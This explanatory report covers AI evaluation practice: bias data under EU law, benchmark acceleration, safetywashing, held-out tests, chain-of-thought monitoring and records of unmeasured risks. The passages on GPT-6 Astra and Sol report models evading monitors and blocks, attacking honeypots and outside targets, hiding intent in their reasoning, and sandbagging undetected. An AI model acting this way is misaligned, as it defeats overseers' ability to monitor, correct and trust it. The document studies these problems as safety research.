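Collecting the data creates risks. A leak could expose a pupil's religion or illness, and a later owner of the company could use the records for another purpose. Andrus and colleagues raise questions that better security wouldn't settle, such as who defines the categories, whether people have meaningfully consented, and whether a private company should be inferring anyone's race. Consent is especially doubtful in a school, where pupils may think they have to answer. The researchers also ask what companies should do about bias when they don't have such data, and they don't conclude that the answer is simply to make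 collection easier.

European law allows some of this collection under strict conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, added a permission for providers of high-risk AI systems. They may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, and they must meet six conditions:

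- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- The provider controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
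- The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including when the results steer a pupil's learning. A tutor that decides what each pupil should study next would probably qualify, but one that only answers questions might not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and the EU has since amended the Act. A company that wants to rely on the permission should check the amended wording, not just the 2024 text.

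The makers can test the tutor without collecting any personal data. They can send it pairs of invented questions that are identical except for a name, a dialect or a mention of a disability, and compare the quality of the replies. This isolates the effect of one detail, but it misses differences that arise over a whole term, for instance because some pupils are less willing to ask a follow-up question and the tutor doesn't offer further help unprompted.

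A school could make the comparison itself if it already holds the data and has a legal basis for using it this way. It would match its records to exam results and send the company only group averages, leaving out any group so small that an average would reveal a pupil's result. For example, if a class has two children of one religion and the school publishes their average mark, each can work out the other's mark.

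Guessing pupils' ethnicity from their names requires no new questions, but it makes gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are of equal size, the true gap in their exam results is 10 marks, and the guess is right for 80% of each group. Each guessed group then contains 80% of one real group and 20% of the other, so the measured gap is (0.8 − 0.2) × 10 = 6 marks. A company could correct for this if it knew the error rate, but it would need some pupils' real ethnicity to estimate that rate. Guessing also creates a sensitive record about pupils who never agreed to one, and that record is often false.

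### Benchmarks that give developers a target

A public benchmark shows developers which skills their models lack, and investors which developers are ahead. Measuring a dangerous capability could therefore speed its development. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (February 2026), Guthmann asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum whether the expected value of benchmarking them is positive.

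Guthmann's list of benefits included better forecasts, knowing when to raise an alarm and which defences to build, and tools for verifying international treaties. He weighed these against the risk of faster AI development and his doubts about whether the United States and China want to coordinate and whether a test score would create much political pressure. He was unsure how benchmarks would affect investment, since they can reduce hype as well as increase it.

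The two people who replied were more pessimistic. Michael Dickens thought faster development was by far the biggest downside, because benchmarks make progress visible to investors and help companies learn to build more powerful systems. He also doubted that anyone with power responds to alarms. His main example was that Anthropic and OpenAI had released models after finding that the models might cross the companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nick Laing thought the effect was very hard to determine but probably negative, and expected that only an obvious leap in capability or a public accident would raise the alarm.

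None of them offered data, and the example of the released models is weaker than it looks. Although the tests didn't stop those releases, Bengio and colleagues report that developers added safeguards because of such tests. Someone who wanted the releases stopped may reasonably call that a failure, but it still shows that people with power sometimes act on test results.

Much of the disagreement is about how often governments act on warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that a benchmark brings a dangerous capability forward by one month but gives governments six months' warning they would not otherwise have had. If the chance that they use the warning is *q*, the expected gain in time to prepare is 6*q* − 1 months, which is positive when *q* is above one in six. Dickens seems to think *q* is close to zero. If so, even a small acceleration makes the benchmark harmful. If the acceleration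 is only a week, *q* needs to exceed only about 4%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides some evidence on whether publishing a benchmark accelerates the skill it tests. It found at most a small lead on benchmarks that companies had optimised for, and the lead would probably have been larger if the acceleration were great. But a comparison between benchmarks can't detect an effect that raises every skill at once, as would happen if good scores attracted investment to the whole industry.

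Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmarks mainly affect which research survives. They think shared tests make progress comparable and easier to coordinate, but also lead researchers to neglect ideas that don't score well yet. Neural approaches to machine translation existed by 1997, for example, but statistical methods dominated for decades, partly because benchmarks and engineering tools favoured them. Neural translation also needed more computing power and data before it could outperform statistical methods, so benchmarks were not the only cause of the delay. If Lotfi and colleagues are right, a new benchmark speeds up some work by drawing people away from other work, and whether that is harmful depends on what they would have done instead. A benchmark for defending computer systems might attract researchers who would otherwise have worked on making models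 more capable in general.

Better evidence would require an experiment. A benchmark builder could prepare 20 pairs of comparable skills, publish a test for one randomly chosen skill in each pair, and keep the other test private. An independent group would then measure both skills in new models for two years, using new questions throughout because models might have memorised the published ones. If the published skills improved faster, that would show that benchmarks accelerate what they measure. The experiment would miss any effect on total investment. To detect that, researchers would need to ask investors what had changed their minds, or compare spending before and after prominent results. To estimate the benefits, they would have to record which decisions about releases, funding or regulation changed because of a result, and whether a private test would have changed them too.

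Until there is such evidence, a builder worried about acceleration can measure a dangerous capability without running a public leaderboard. A government institute could keep the tasks private and announce only whether a model had passed a level fixed in advance. Developers would have less to aim at, and investors would have no ranking. But forecasters would lose the detailed scores they use to estimate trends, and the public would have to trust the institute. This seems worthwhile for offensive hacking, where greater capability is itself dangerous, but not for school mathematics, where companies already have many other tests to aim at.

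### Safety scores that track capability

The same worry applies to some benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks. If scores rise whenever models become more capable, publishing the benchmark gives developers another capability target. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They gathered dozens of language models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and reduced them to one number per model using principal component analysis, which summarises measurements that rise and fall together. They then calculated how closely this number correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. The correlations were high for several popular tests, including TruthfulQA and ETHICS, but low or negative for others, such as MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models behave unethically in text-based games.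 More capable models did worse on WMDP, where knowing less counts as safer.

The choice of metric also mattered. Calibration is the degree to which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model gets more answers right, and it tracked capability closely. Another measure, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, tracked capability much less closely. A researcher could therefore report progress on calibration or no progress from the same models' answers, depending on the metric.

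A safety test can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more facts will make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. But the score will rise through ordinary development even if no one works on safety, so a rise is poor evidence that safety work has succeeded. Such a test is also the easiest to leave out of a safety suite, because a capability benchmark already provides most of the information.

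Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that the bias test BBQ tracked reasoning better than it tracked bias, which supports part of this. Their refusal tests held up, so the problem doesn't affect every safety benchmark. Both studies show which safety benchmarks could accelerate capabilities if published, but neither shows that publishing them has done so.

Benchmark builders can check for the problem before publishing by running their test on models that differ widely in capability. If the scores mostly track capability, the builders can change the metric or report how much better each model does than expected from its capability. Suppose a new version of the tutor scores 8 points higher on a test of truthful answers, and models that improved as much at mathematics typically gained 7. The makers should claim about one point of progress on truthfulness, and only if the test is precise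 enough to detect a difference that small.

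## Measuring a property without training or selecting on it

Some benchmark builders refuse to score a property because they expect developers to train on the score until it no longer tracks the property, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the tutor's makers had a dependence score, they might produce a tutor that does well on the dependence test but still leaves pupils helpless in exams. Without a score, though, they can't tell whether the star ratings are already making dependence worse. A held-out measure is a compromise in which the makers measure dependence but try not to train or select on the result.

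### Setting up a held-out measure

Suppose the makers decide on a paper quiz that pupils sit at the end of each term without the tutor, both in schools that use it and in comparable schools that don't. They need to do four things to keep the quiz held out:

1. Separate the people who measure from the people who train. A university team writes and marks the quiz. Nobody who trains the tutor sees the questions or earns a bonus that depends on the results.
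2. Limit how often the trainers see results. The company chooses a version first, and the university team tests only that one. It reports whether the gap between the two groups of schools exceeds a limit, because a score for every topic would be easier to train towards.
3. Keep the questions private. A pupil who remembers a question may type it into the tutor that evening, and the conversation may then enter the training data. The university team therefore writes new questions each term, and the company searches its data for old ones.
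4. Decide beforehand what a bad result leads to. The makers might agree that a gap of more than eight marks stops the release until they have found the cause. If they leave this until the results arrive, they will have a finished product and a sales deadline, and they will easily find reasons to doubt the quiz.

Large developers take similar precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, describes tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

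OpenAI built other tests only after Astra's training had ended, so Astra can't have trained on them, although it may have trained on similar situations. In one test, a second model has just blocked an action that the model under test requested. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model encounters a warning such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

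### Choosing the best of 20 versions

A company that keeps a test out of training still selects on it if it uses the scores to choose between versions. Suppose the tutor's makers have 20 versions, each with a true score of 70 out of 100. The measured scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about what a test of 500 questions would have. Some versions will score above 70 by luck, and the company will choose the one with the highest score.

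If the noise is normally distributed and independent between versions, the highest of *n* scores exceeds the true score on average by

E = σ · n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. For 20 versions, the result is about 1.87σ, or 3.7 points. The winner will score about 73.7 even though it is no better than the others.

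| Versions compared | Overstatement in standard deviations | Overstatement if the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Comparing fewer versions reduces the effect of luck only slowly, so it is better to test the winner again. The second test needs new questions, because the winner may have scored well partly by luck in which questions the first test included.

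In practice, some versions really are better than others. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will score about 5.3 points above the average. Choosing on the score will then have improved the tutor by about 2.6 points, half the improvement that the score indicates.

### When a held-out test fails

Suppose the tutor fails the quiz. The makers look for the cause and find that pupils with homework due the next morning give five stars only to full solutions. They remove those ratings from the training data, retrain the tutor and ask the university team to test it with new questions. Since the makers haven't trained the tutor to do well on the quiz, a pass is good evidence that they have fixed the problem.

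The makers could instead train the tutor on quiz-style questions until it passes. This may be quicker and may even help some pupils. But the tutor could also pass by drilling pupils in the kind of question the quiz contains, and the makers would no longer have a test that could detect this.

Suppose there is an even chance that the retrained tutor still causes harmful dependence. A harmless tutor passes the quiz 95% of the time, and a harmful one passes 5% of the time. A pass then lowers the estimated chance that the tutor is harmful from 50% to 5%. If training on the quiz has raised a harmful tutor's chance of passing to 90%, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 49%.

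Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. If the makers submit 20 slightly different versions, all equally harmful, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Each retest makes the test somewhat less informative, even when the makers fix the causes of failures. They can slow this by splitting the questions into two sets, studying failures on the first and keeping the second sealed until they think the repair is finished.

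OpenAI faced this choice after July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The company built a test that gives models extremely hard hacking problems and plants a honeypot, an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. It did not build training exercises to match the test, but it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none.

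That is better evidence than a pass after training on honeypots would have been. However, Astra's reasoning in this test often considered how OpenAI had designed the task or would grade it, especially whether the problem was deliberately impossible. OpenAI says developers can treat tests where this happens much like tests a model has already seen in training.

The UK AI Security Institute also got a less reassuring result from its own test, which simulated hard hacking challenges with internet access apparently left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Still, a developer's held-out tests can easily resemble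 its training exercises by accident, which is a good reason to have outsiders write some of them.

### Why researchers advised against training on written reasoning

The most important example of holding something out of training is the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A second model, called a monitor, can read this text for signs that the first intends to cheat or deceive. Models often state such plans openly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which summarises a paper by Baker and colleagues, gives the example "Let's hack".

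Baker and colleagues found that penalising such thoughts leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and teaches models to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. It acknowledged that unrestricted reasoning may be unfit for users to read, and suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean it up.

The reasoning is informative because training normally rewards only the answer. This puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, and some pressure on it to help the model get the answer right. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several rival laboratories, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the opportunity could end if developers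 change the rewards or adopt designs in which models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words.

Keeping the reasoning out of training doesn't prevent developers from measuring how informative it is. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitorability means how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. The company built 13 evaluations, of three kinds:

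- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the behaviour changed.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and check whether a monitor can tell which the model used.
- Outcome-property evaluations check whether a monitor can predict something that testers can verify independently, such as whether the model's code cheats its tests.

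In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. Monitorability did not fall materially over two large training runs, but OpenAI warned that two runs were little evidence and that longer ones might behave differently. One limitation of the tests was that monitors did poorly on the one designed to detect reasoning about sycophancy.

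OpenAI has since released data and code from these evaluations so that other developers can report comparable results, though some of the evaluations rely on private or restricted data. Publication also lets anyone train on the released data.

### When graders see the reasoning by accident

If an automated grader can read a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, it may reward or punish that reasoning. OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines say that graders should not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accidentally let graders see it before then.

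Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, describes two more cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A different error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. In an earlier model, Opus 4, the cause seems to have been confusion within Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid such training.

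Redwood suggests that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received could have caught the largest error. If 8% of the examples contained reasoning, the chance of drawing none would be about one in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A better check for rare errors is to alter only the reasoning in many examples and see whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

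The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect it, scanned its earlier training runs and found that some of its graders had received the reasoning too. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training examples. OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little damage, because access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards and monitorability stayed fairly constant.

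Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, but points out that the evidence can't rule out a small, specific effect. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected examples, or about 15 in every million training examples, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without otherwise changing its reasoning. The company would then lose the evidence it most needed, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood thinks suppression of this general kind is unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

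Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one rule, because training that rewards only a model's answers can still change how it reasons. Developers also sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, which may pass on reasoning that is already less candid.

### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI found that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its earlier models, even though the company is "fairly confident" that its graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Astra's chain of thought was less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model was better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had previously described the lack of this ability as a good thing.

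In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could make it write disproportionately little reasoning, which sometimes let it evade a monitor that had access only to that reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform on an evaluation, it could do so without monitors detecting it. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do.

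OpenAI is still investigating the cause. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. As it did, Astra also got better at solving problems without writing any reasoning. The UK institute's results suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. When a model doesn't need to write down its steps, a monitor has less to read, whether or not anyone has graded the reasoning.

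OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase in control. But Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped Transformers alarmed several safety experts. Looped Transformers pass information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation between written words. The experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

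OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying its tests showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Some of that evidence depends on the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor that judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning gave Astra 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, and part of the improvement may not be real. The honeypot test is stronger on this point because it scores what the model does.

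OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Earlier checks should make it easier to find out when and why monitorability falls. They also give engineers more chances to abandon runs with poor scores and continue those with good ones, which would turn the held-out measure into a basis for selection.

The September guidelines create a similar risk by recommending that developers block models that recognise too often that they are being tested. If developers detect this by reading a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with Astra, a model that still recognises tests but no longer mentions them could pass.

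### The case for training on a known fault

A serious objection to holding a measure out is that a fault the developer knows about but doesn't train away still harms users. Suppose the quiz shows that pupils lose ten marks by using the tutor, and that training on the quiz would halve the loss immediately, while finding the cause would take two terms. Waiting would mean that pupils lose an extra five marks in each of those terms so that the company could preserve its test. The pupils haven't agreed to this, and most would presumably rather have the marks.

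The developer can often avoid the conflict by training against the fault with other material, as OpenAI did when it penalised cheating outside the honeypot test. If a model's reasoning reveals that it is cheating, the developer can fix the exercises that allow cheating, or penalise the cheating without grading the reasoning. It can also delay the release or withdraw the product, so that the burden falls on the company instead of its users.

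When none of these is possible, the decision depends largely on how easily the developer could replace the test. The university team can write a new quiz in a different format at low cost. If training on the old quiz would help pupils, the makers should do it, stop treating that quiz as evidence, and use the new one to check whether the improvement is real.

Developers have no comparable substitute for the chain of thought, since monitors that see only actions and answers do much worse. They therefore have good reason not to train on it, even if this leaves faults that affect users. That reason weakens as monitorability falls, because the chain of thought then reveals less. OpenAI is investigating monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its words, and training methods that would encourage monitorable reasoning without rewarding concealment. If it adopts these training methods,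 it will be training on monitorability and will need a separate held-out test to find out whether they have worked.

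## Writing down what is not measured

Suppose the tutor's makers decide against the term-long trial and leave dependence unmeasured. A year later, neither a school reading the results page nor a new engineer at the company can tell whether anyone considered dependence. A short written record prevents this. Existing rules already call for something similar but leave most of the content to the developer.

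### What NIST and the EU ask developers to document

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. An organisation that follows it first lists its system's risks, a stage called "map", and then chooses ways to measure them, starting with the most significant. It should also document the risks that "will not – or cannot – be measured", according to item MEASURE 1.1 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). For the tutor, dependence falls under "will not", and how ethical the tutor is falls under "cannot".

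NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, suggests that organisations justify each decision not to measure a mapped risk and list the metrics they considered but didn't use. Such a list would show a school that the company had considered a questionnaire and a term-long trial and rejected both. NIST's profile for generative AI includes a matching action, which is to track and document risks that organisations can't measure (MS-1.1-009 in myctrl.tools' index, *Measure 1*).

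None of this helps with risks that nobody mapped, because they never reach the list. The items also don't specify who should approve a decision not to measure or when that decision lapses. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording and numbering may change.

The EU's rules are stricter for a few risks and vaguer about the rest. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A provider that follows the Code has to evaluate its model for each of the four risks the Code names, such as loss of control, and define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The provider can't skip an evaluation because the material is classified, since the Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the acceptable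 methods.

For any other risk, the provider compiles a list of candidates, analyses them and keeps those it judges to be systemic. It then describes this process in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such providers. Neither the measure on identifying risks nor the one on documenting them requires the provider to give a reason for each candidate it dropped. The AI Office could therefore read a full account of how a provider sorts risks without learning that it had, for example, considered emotional reliance on chatbots and dropped it. However, the report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for accepting the remaining risks would no longer hold, which is close to a reopening trigger.

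The public may see only a summary of the report. The lead drafters of this part of the Code assumed that it would apply to five to 15 providers, which leaves out the tutor's makers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary even for those providers, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

### The nuclear entry in OpenAI's framework

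OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a real record of a property that a company stopped tracking closely. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets thresholds for these and tests for them before each major release. It won't release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. To be tracked, a capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria. The last column of the table applies these criteria to the tutor.

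| Criterion | Meaning | Pupils' dependence on the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | There is a path to harm, but not on this scale |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Yes, with a term-long trial |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Almost certainly not |
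| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, since pupils could already copy answers |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | No, it builds up slowly and teachers may be able to reverse it |

The criteria reserve OpenAI's closest attention for catastrophes, as intended, but a company that used them to decide what to measure at all would miss most slow harms.

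OpenAI has a second list, of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. The categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (doing worse in a test than in real use), autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and tests for them, reviewing them periodically, and publishing summaries where feasible. Each entry also has a "potential response".

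Version 2 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities onto this list and explained why in a paragraph. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In the meantime, it trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. It plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

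This is a fairly good record, because a reader learns what OpenAI moved, why, what it does instead and what it might do next. But persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from the framework in the same version, is on neither list.

The nuclear entry still has gaps. OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria the capability fails, and its reasons support different conclusions. If the knowledge is classified, OpenAI can't tell how much its models would help someone build a weapon, so the risk is unknown and a better test is needed. If the main obstacle is getting fissile material, the risk may be low however much a model knows, and the supply of that material needs monitoring.

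The reasons also concern nuclear weapons, although the entry covers radiological weapons too. A device that spreads radioactive material doesn't need a working weapon design, so secrecy about weapon design is a weak reason not to track radiological capabilities. OpenAI calls the two risks related but distinct, and says it will prioritize research on nuclear risks because they are probably much more severe. It gives no separate reason for moving radiological capabilities.

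Finally, the entry has no thresholds, no review date and no condition that would return it to the tracked list. Refusal tests don't fill the gap, because they measure whether a model declines to help, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal.

The entry on sandbagging is more useful in one respect, because it includes a fallback. If OpenAI can't find a way to make a model show its full ability, it can use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. People can still make a decision when a result is missing if the record states what to assume in its place.

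### Stating scope and mapping blind spots

Most safety benchmarks are documented in less detail than the nuclear entry. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and recommend that each include a limitations section listing the risks it covers, the risks it excludes and its assumptions about how people will use the system. Someone who reads that a jailbreak test excludes manipulation over several turns, for instance, won't treat a good score as evidence about long conversations.

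Assumptions about how a model is used can matter as much as the list of risks. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are among real users. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. But self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries, while requests for sexual content made up 5.93%. The formula gives about one unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A benchmark builder who can't estimate how common the requests are should say so, because readers will otherwise assume that similar refusal rates mean similar exposure.

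Yu and colleagues work out what a limitations section should contain by sorting risks into four groups, based on whether anyone is aware of them and whether anyone understands them. The tutor's makers could use the same groups.

| Group | Example for the tutor | What the makers can write |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns: people expect the risk and understand it | Wrong solutions | A benchmark score |
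| Known unknowns: people expect the risk but don't yet understand it | Dependence | A test result or an exclusion record |
| Unknown knowns: other researchers have documented the risk, but the makers haven't noticed it | Worse help for pupils who write unlike those in the training data | Nothing, until they search other fields |
| Unknown unknowns: nobody has foreseen the risk | None, by definition | A description of how they look for surprises |

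Exclusion records belong mainly in the second row. A literature search can move risks from the third row into the second, but documentation cannot cover the fourth. For that row, Yu and colleagues recommend open-ended methods, such as software that generates unusual prompts, and channels through which outsiders can report failures. Teachers are one such channel for the tutor's makers, who heard about dependence from a teacher.

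*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows readers what is missing from already published scores, without giving grades. The tool combines public information on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For non-specialists, it provides three fixed notes for each one of the benchmarks: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

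The median benchmark had information for only about three of the 28 fields in the tool's template (10.7%). No benchmark had a link to a plan registered before testing or a note on whether its builders still maintained it. The 10.7% probably understates how much builders documented, because the tool takes its descriptions from automatically generated cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The builders of the others may have documented them somewhere the tool doesn't look. Stronger evidence of incomplete reporting comes from 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. Outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings that someone would need to repeat the test, and developers supplied none.

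Every card describes an existing benchmark. No benchmark of dependence has a card, so a school could read all the cards for a maths tutor and never come across dependence. A developer therefore has to record separately which properties it left unmeasured.

Reuel and colleagues also warn that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand. A company that wrote a page on every property it doesn't measure, including skill at composing chess problems, would soon stop. It can instead document only the properties that someone has raised as a concern and those whose collapse would leave people worse off than today, as in Neth's condition.

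### An exclusion record for the tutor

The record below is invented, like the company. It uses the results of the best-of-*n* probe and the calculation of a trial's value, in which harmful dependence caused a loss of 100 points and a trial with 80% accuracy was worth 2.8 points. If the makers put that loss at £4 million, a point is £40,000 and the trial is worth £112,000.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
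|---|---|
| Property | Dependence: pupils do worse without the tutor than they would have done had they never used it |
| Form of exclusion | Nobody measures it. The company won't run a term-long trial with an unaided exam |
| Ground | Cost. The trial would cost £150,000 and is worth about £112,000, counting harm to pupils as well as to the company |
| Evidence | A teacher reports poor results in written exams. When the makers chose the reply with the best predicted rating out of 64, full solutions rose from 60 to 136 in 200 questions. The estimated 20% chance of harm is a guess |
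| Channels of pressure | Pupils' stars favour full solutions. Paid raters probably do too. In nine of 11 A/B tests, the winning version gave more full solutions. The effect of counting weekly sessions is unknown |
| Safeguard | The tutor withholds a full solution until the pupil has tried the question |
| Substitute checks | For each new version, count full solutions on the same 200 questions, separately for pupils who mention a deadline, and make 100 attempts to get round the safeguard. Interview 12 teachers each term. None of this measures what pupils can do unaided |
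| Claims that may not be made | "Pupils learn more with the tutor." "The tutor does not make pupils dependent." "We have found no evidence of dependence" |
| Owner | The head of learning research. A board member with no sales bonus approves the record |
| Reopening triggers | An outside funder offers more than £38,000 towards the trial, the company changes what it rewards in training, or a second school reports a fall in unaided results |
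| Expiry date | 31 July 2027. No new version ships after that date unless the approver has renewed the record |

The reason for not measuring matters most to a reader, because it determines what would make the decision wrong. Here the reason is money. An offer of £38,000 would reduce the company's share of the cost to what the trial is worth, so any larger offer would remove the reason. If the reason were that no valid test existed, money would be irrelevant, and a reader would watch for a published test instead. A company that gives three or four reasons at once makes the decision much harder to challenge, because it can always fall back on another.

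The record should list anything that could reward the unmeasured property, since such rewards make leaving it unmeasured more worrying. The next engineer can also use this list to tell which changes to training would make the evidence out of date.

Companies may find the forbidden-claims field the hardest to accept. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, give the example of a company that claims its system has the "fewest instances" of bias and hallucination in patient care, though it has tested mostly electronic medical records. They recommend that evaluators declare what is out of scope before any test runs. In the tutor's record, the third claim is the most tempting. The makers could defend it by saying one letter proves nothing, but a parent who read it would assume the company had looked.

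A public record can create security risks for some properties, though not for dependence. If a company writes that it has never tested its safeguards against a certain kind of cyberattack, attackers will learn where to start. In such cases, the company can show the full record to a regulator or an auditor and publish only the property, the reason for not measuring it, and the expiry date.

### No signal does not mean safe

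"No problems found" can mean that nobody tested, that the test couldn't have detected the problem, or that the system passed a good test. Readers tend to take it as reassurance, but only the last case is evidence of safety, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much testing was done.

Suppose the makers try 100 times to get a full solution without attempting the question, and fail every time. If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the true failure rate at a confidence level *c* is

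1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 100 trials and 95% confidence, the limit is about 3%. If pupils make 10,000 such attempts a week, up to 300 could succeed. Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, and calculates that showing a rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, while showing it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but pupils with homework due may be more inventive than the testers.

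A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. Suppose the company sells to 40 schools and, if the tutor causes dependence, each school has a 1% chance of noticing and complaining in any one term. Even if the tutor is harming pupils in every school, there is a 67% chance that a term passes without a complaint. Makers who began with a 20% estimate of harm should therefore lower it only to about 14% after a term without complaints. If the schools had no way to notice the dependence, the estimate should stay at 20%.

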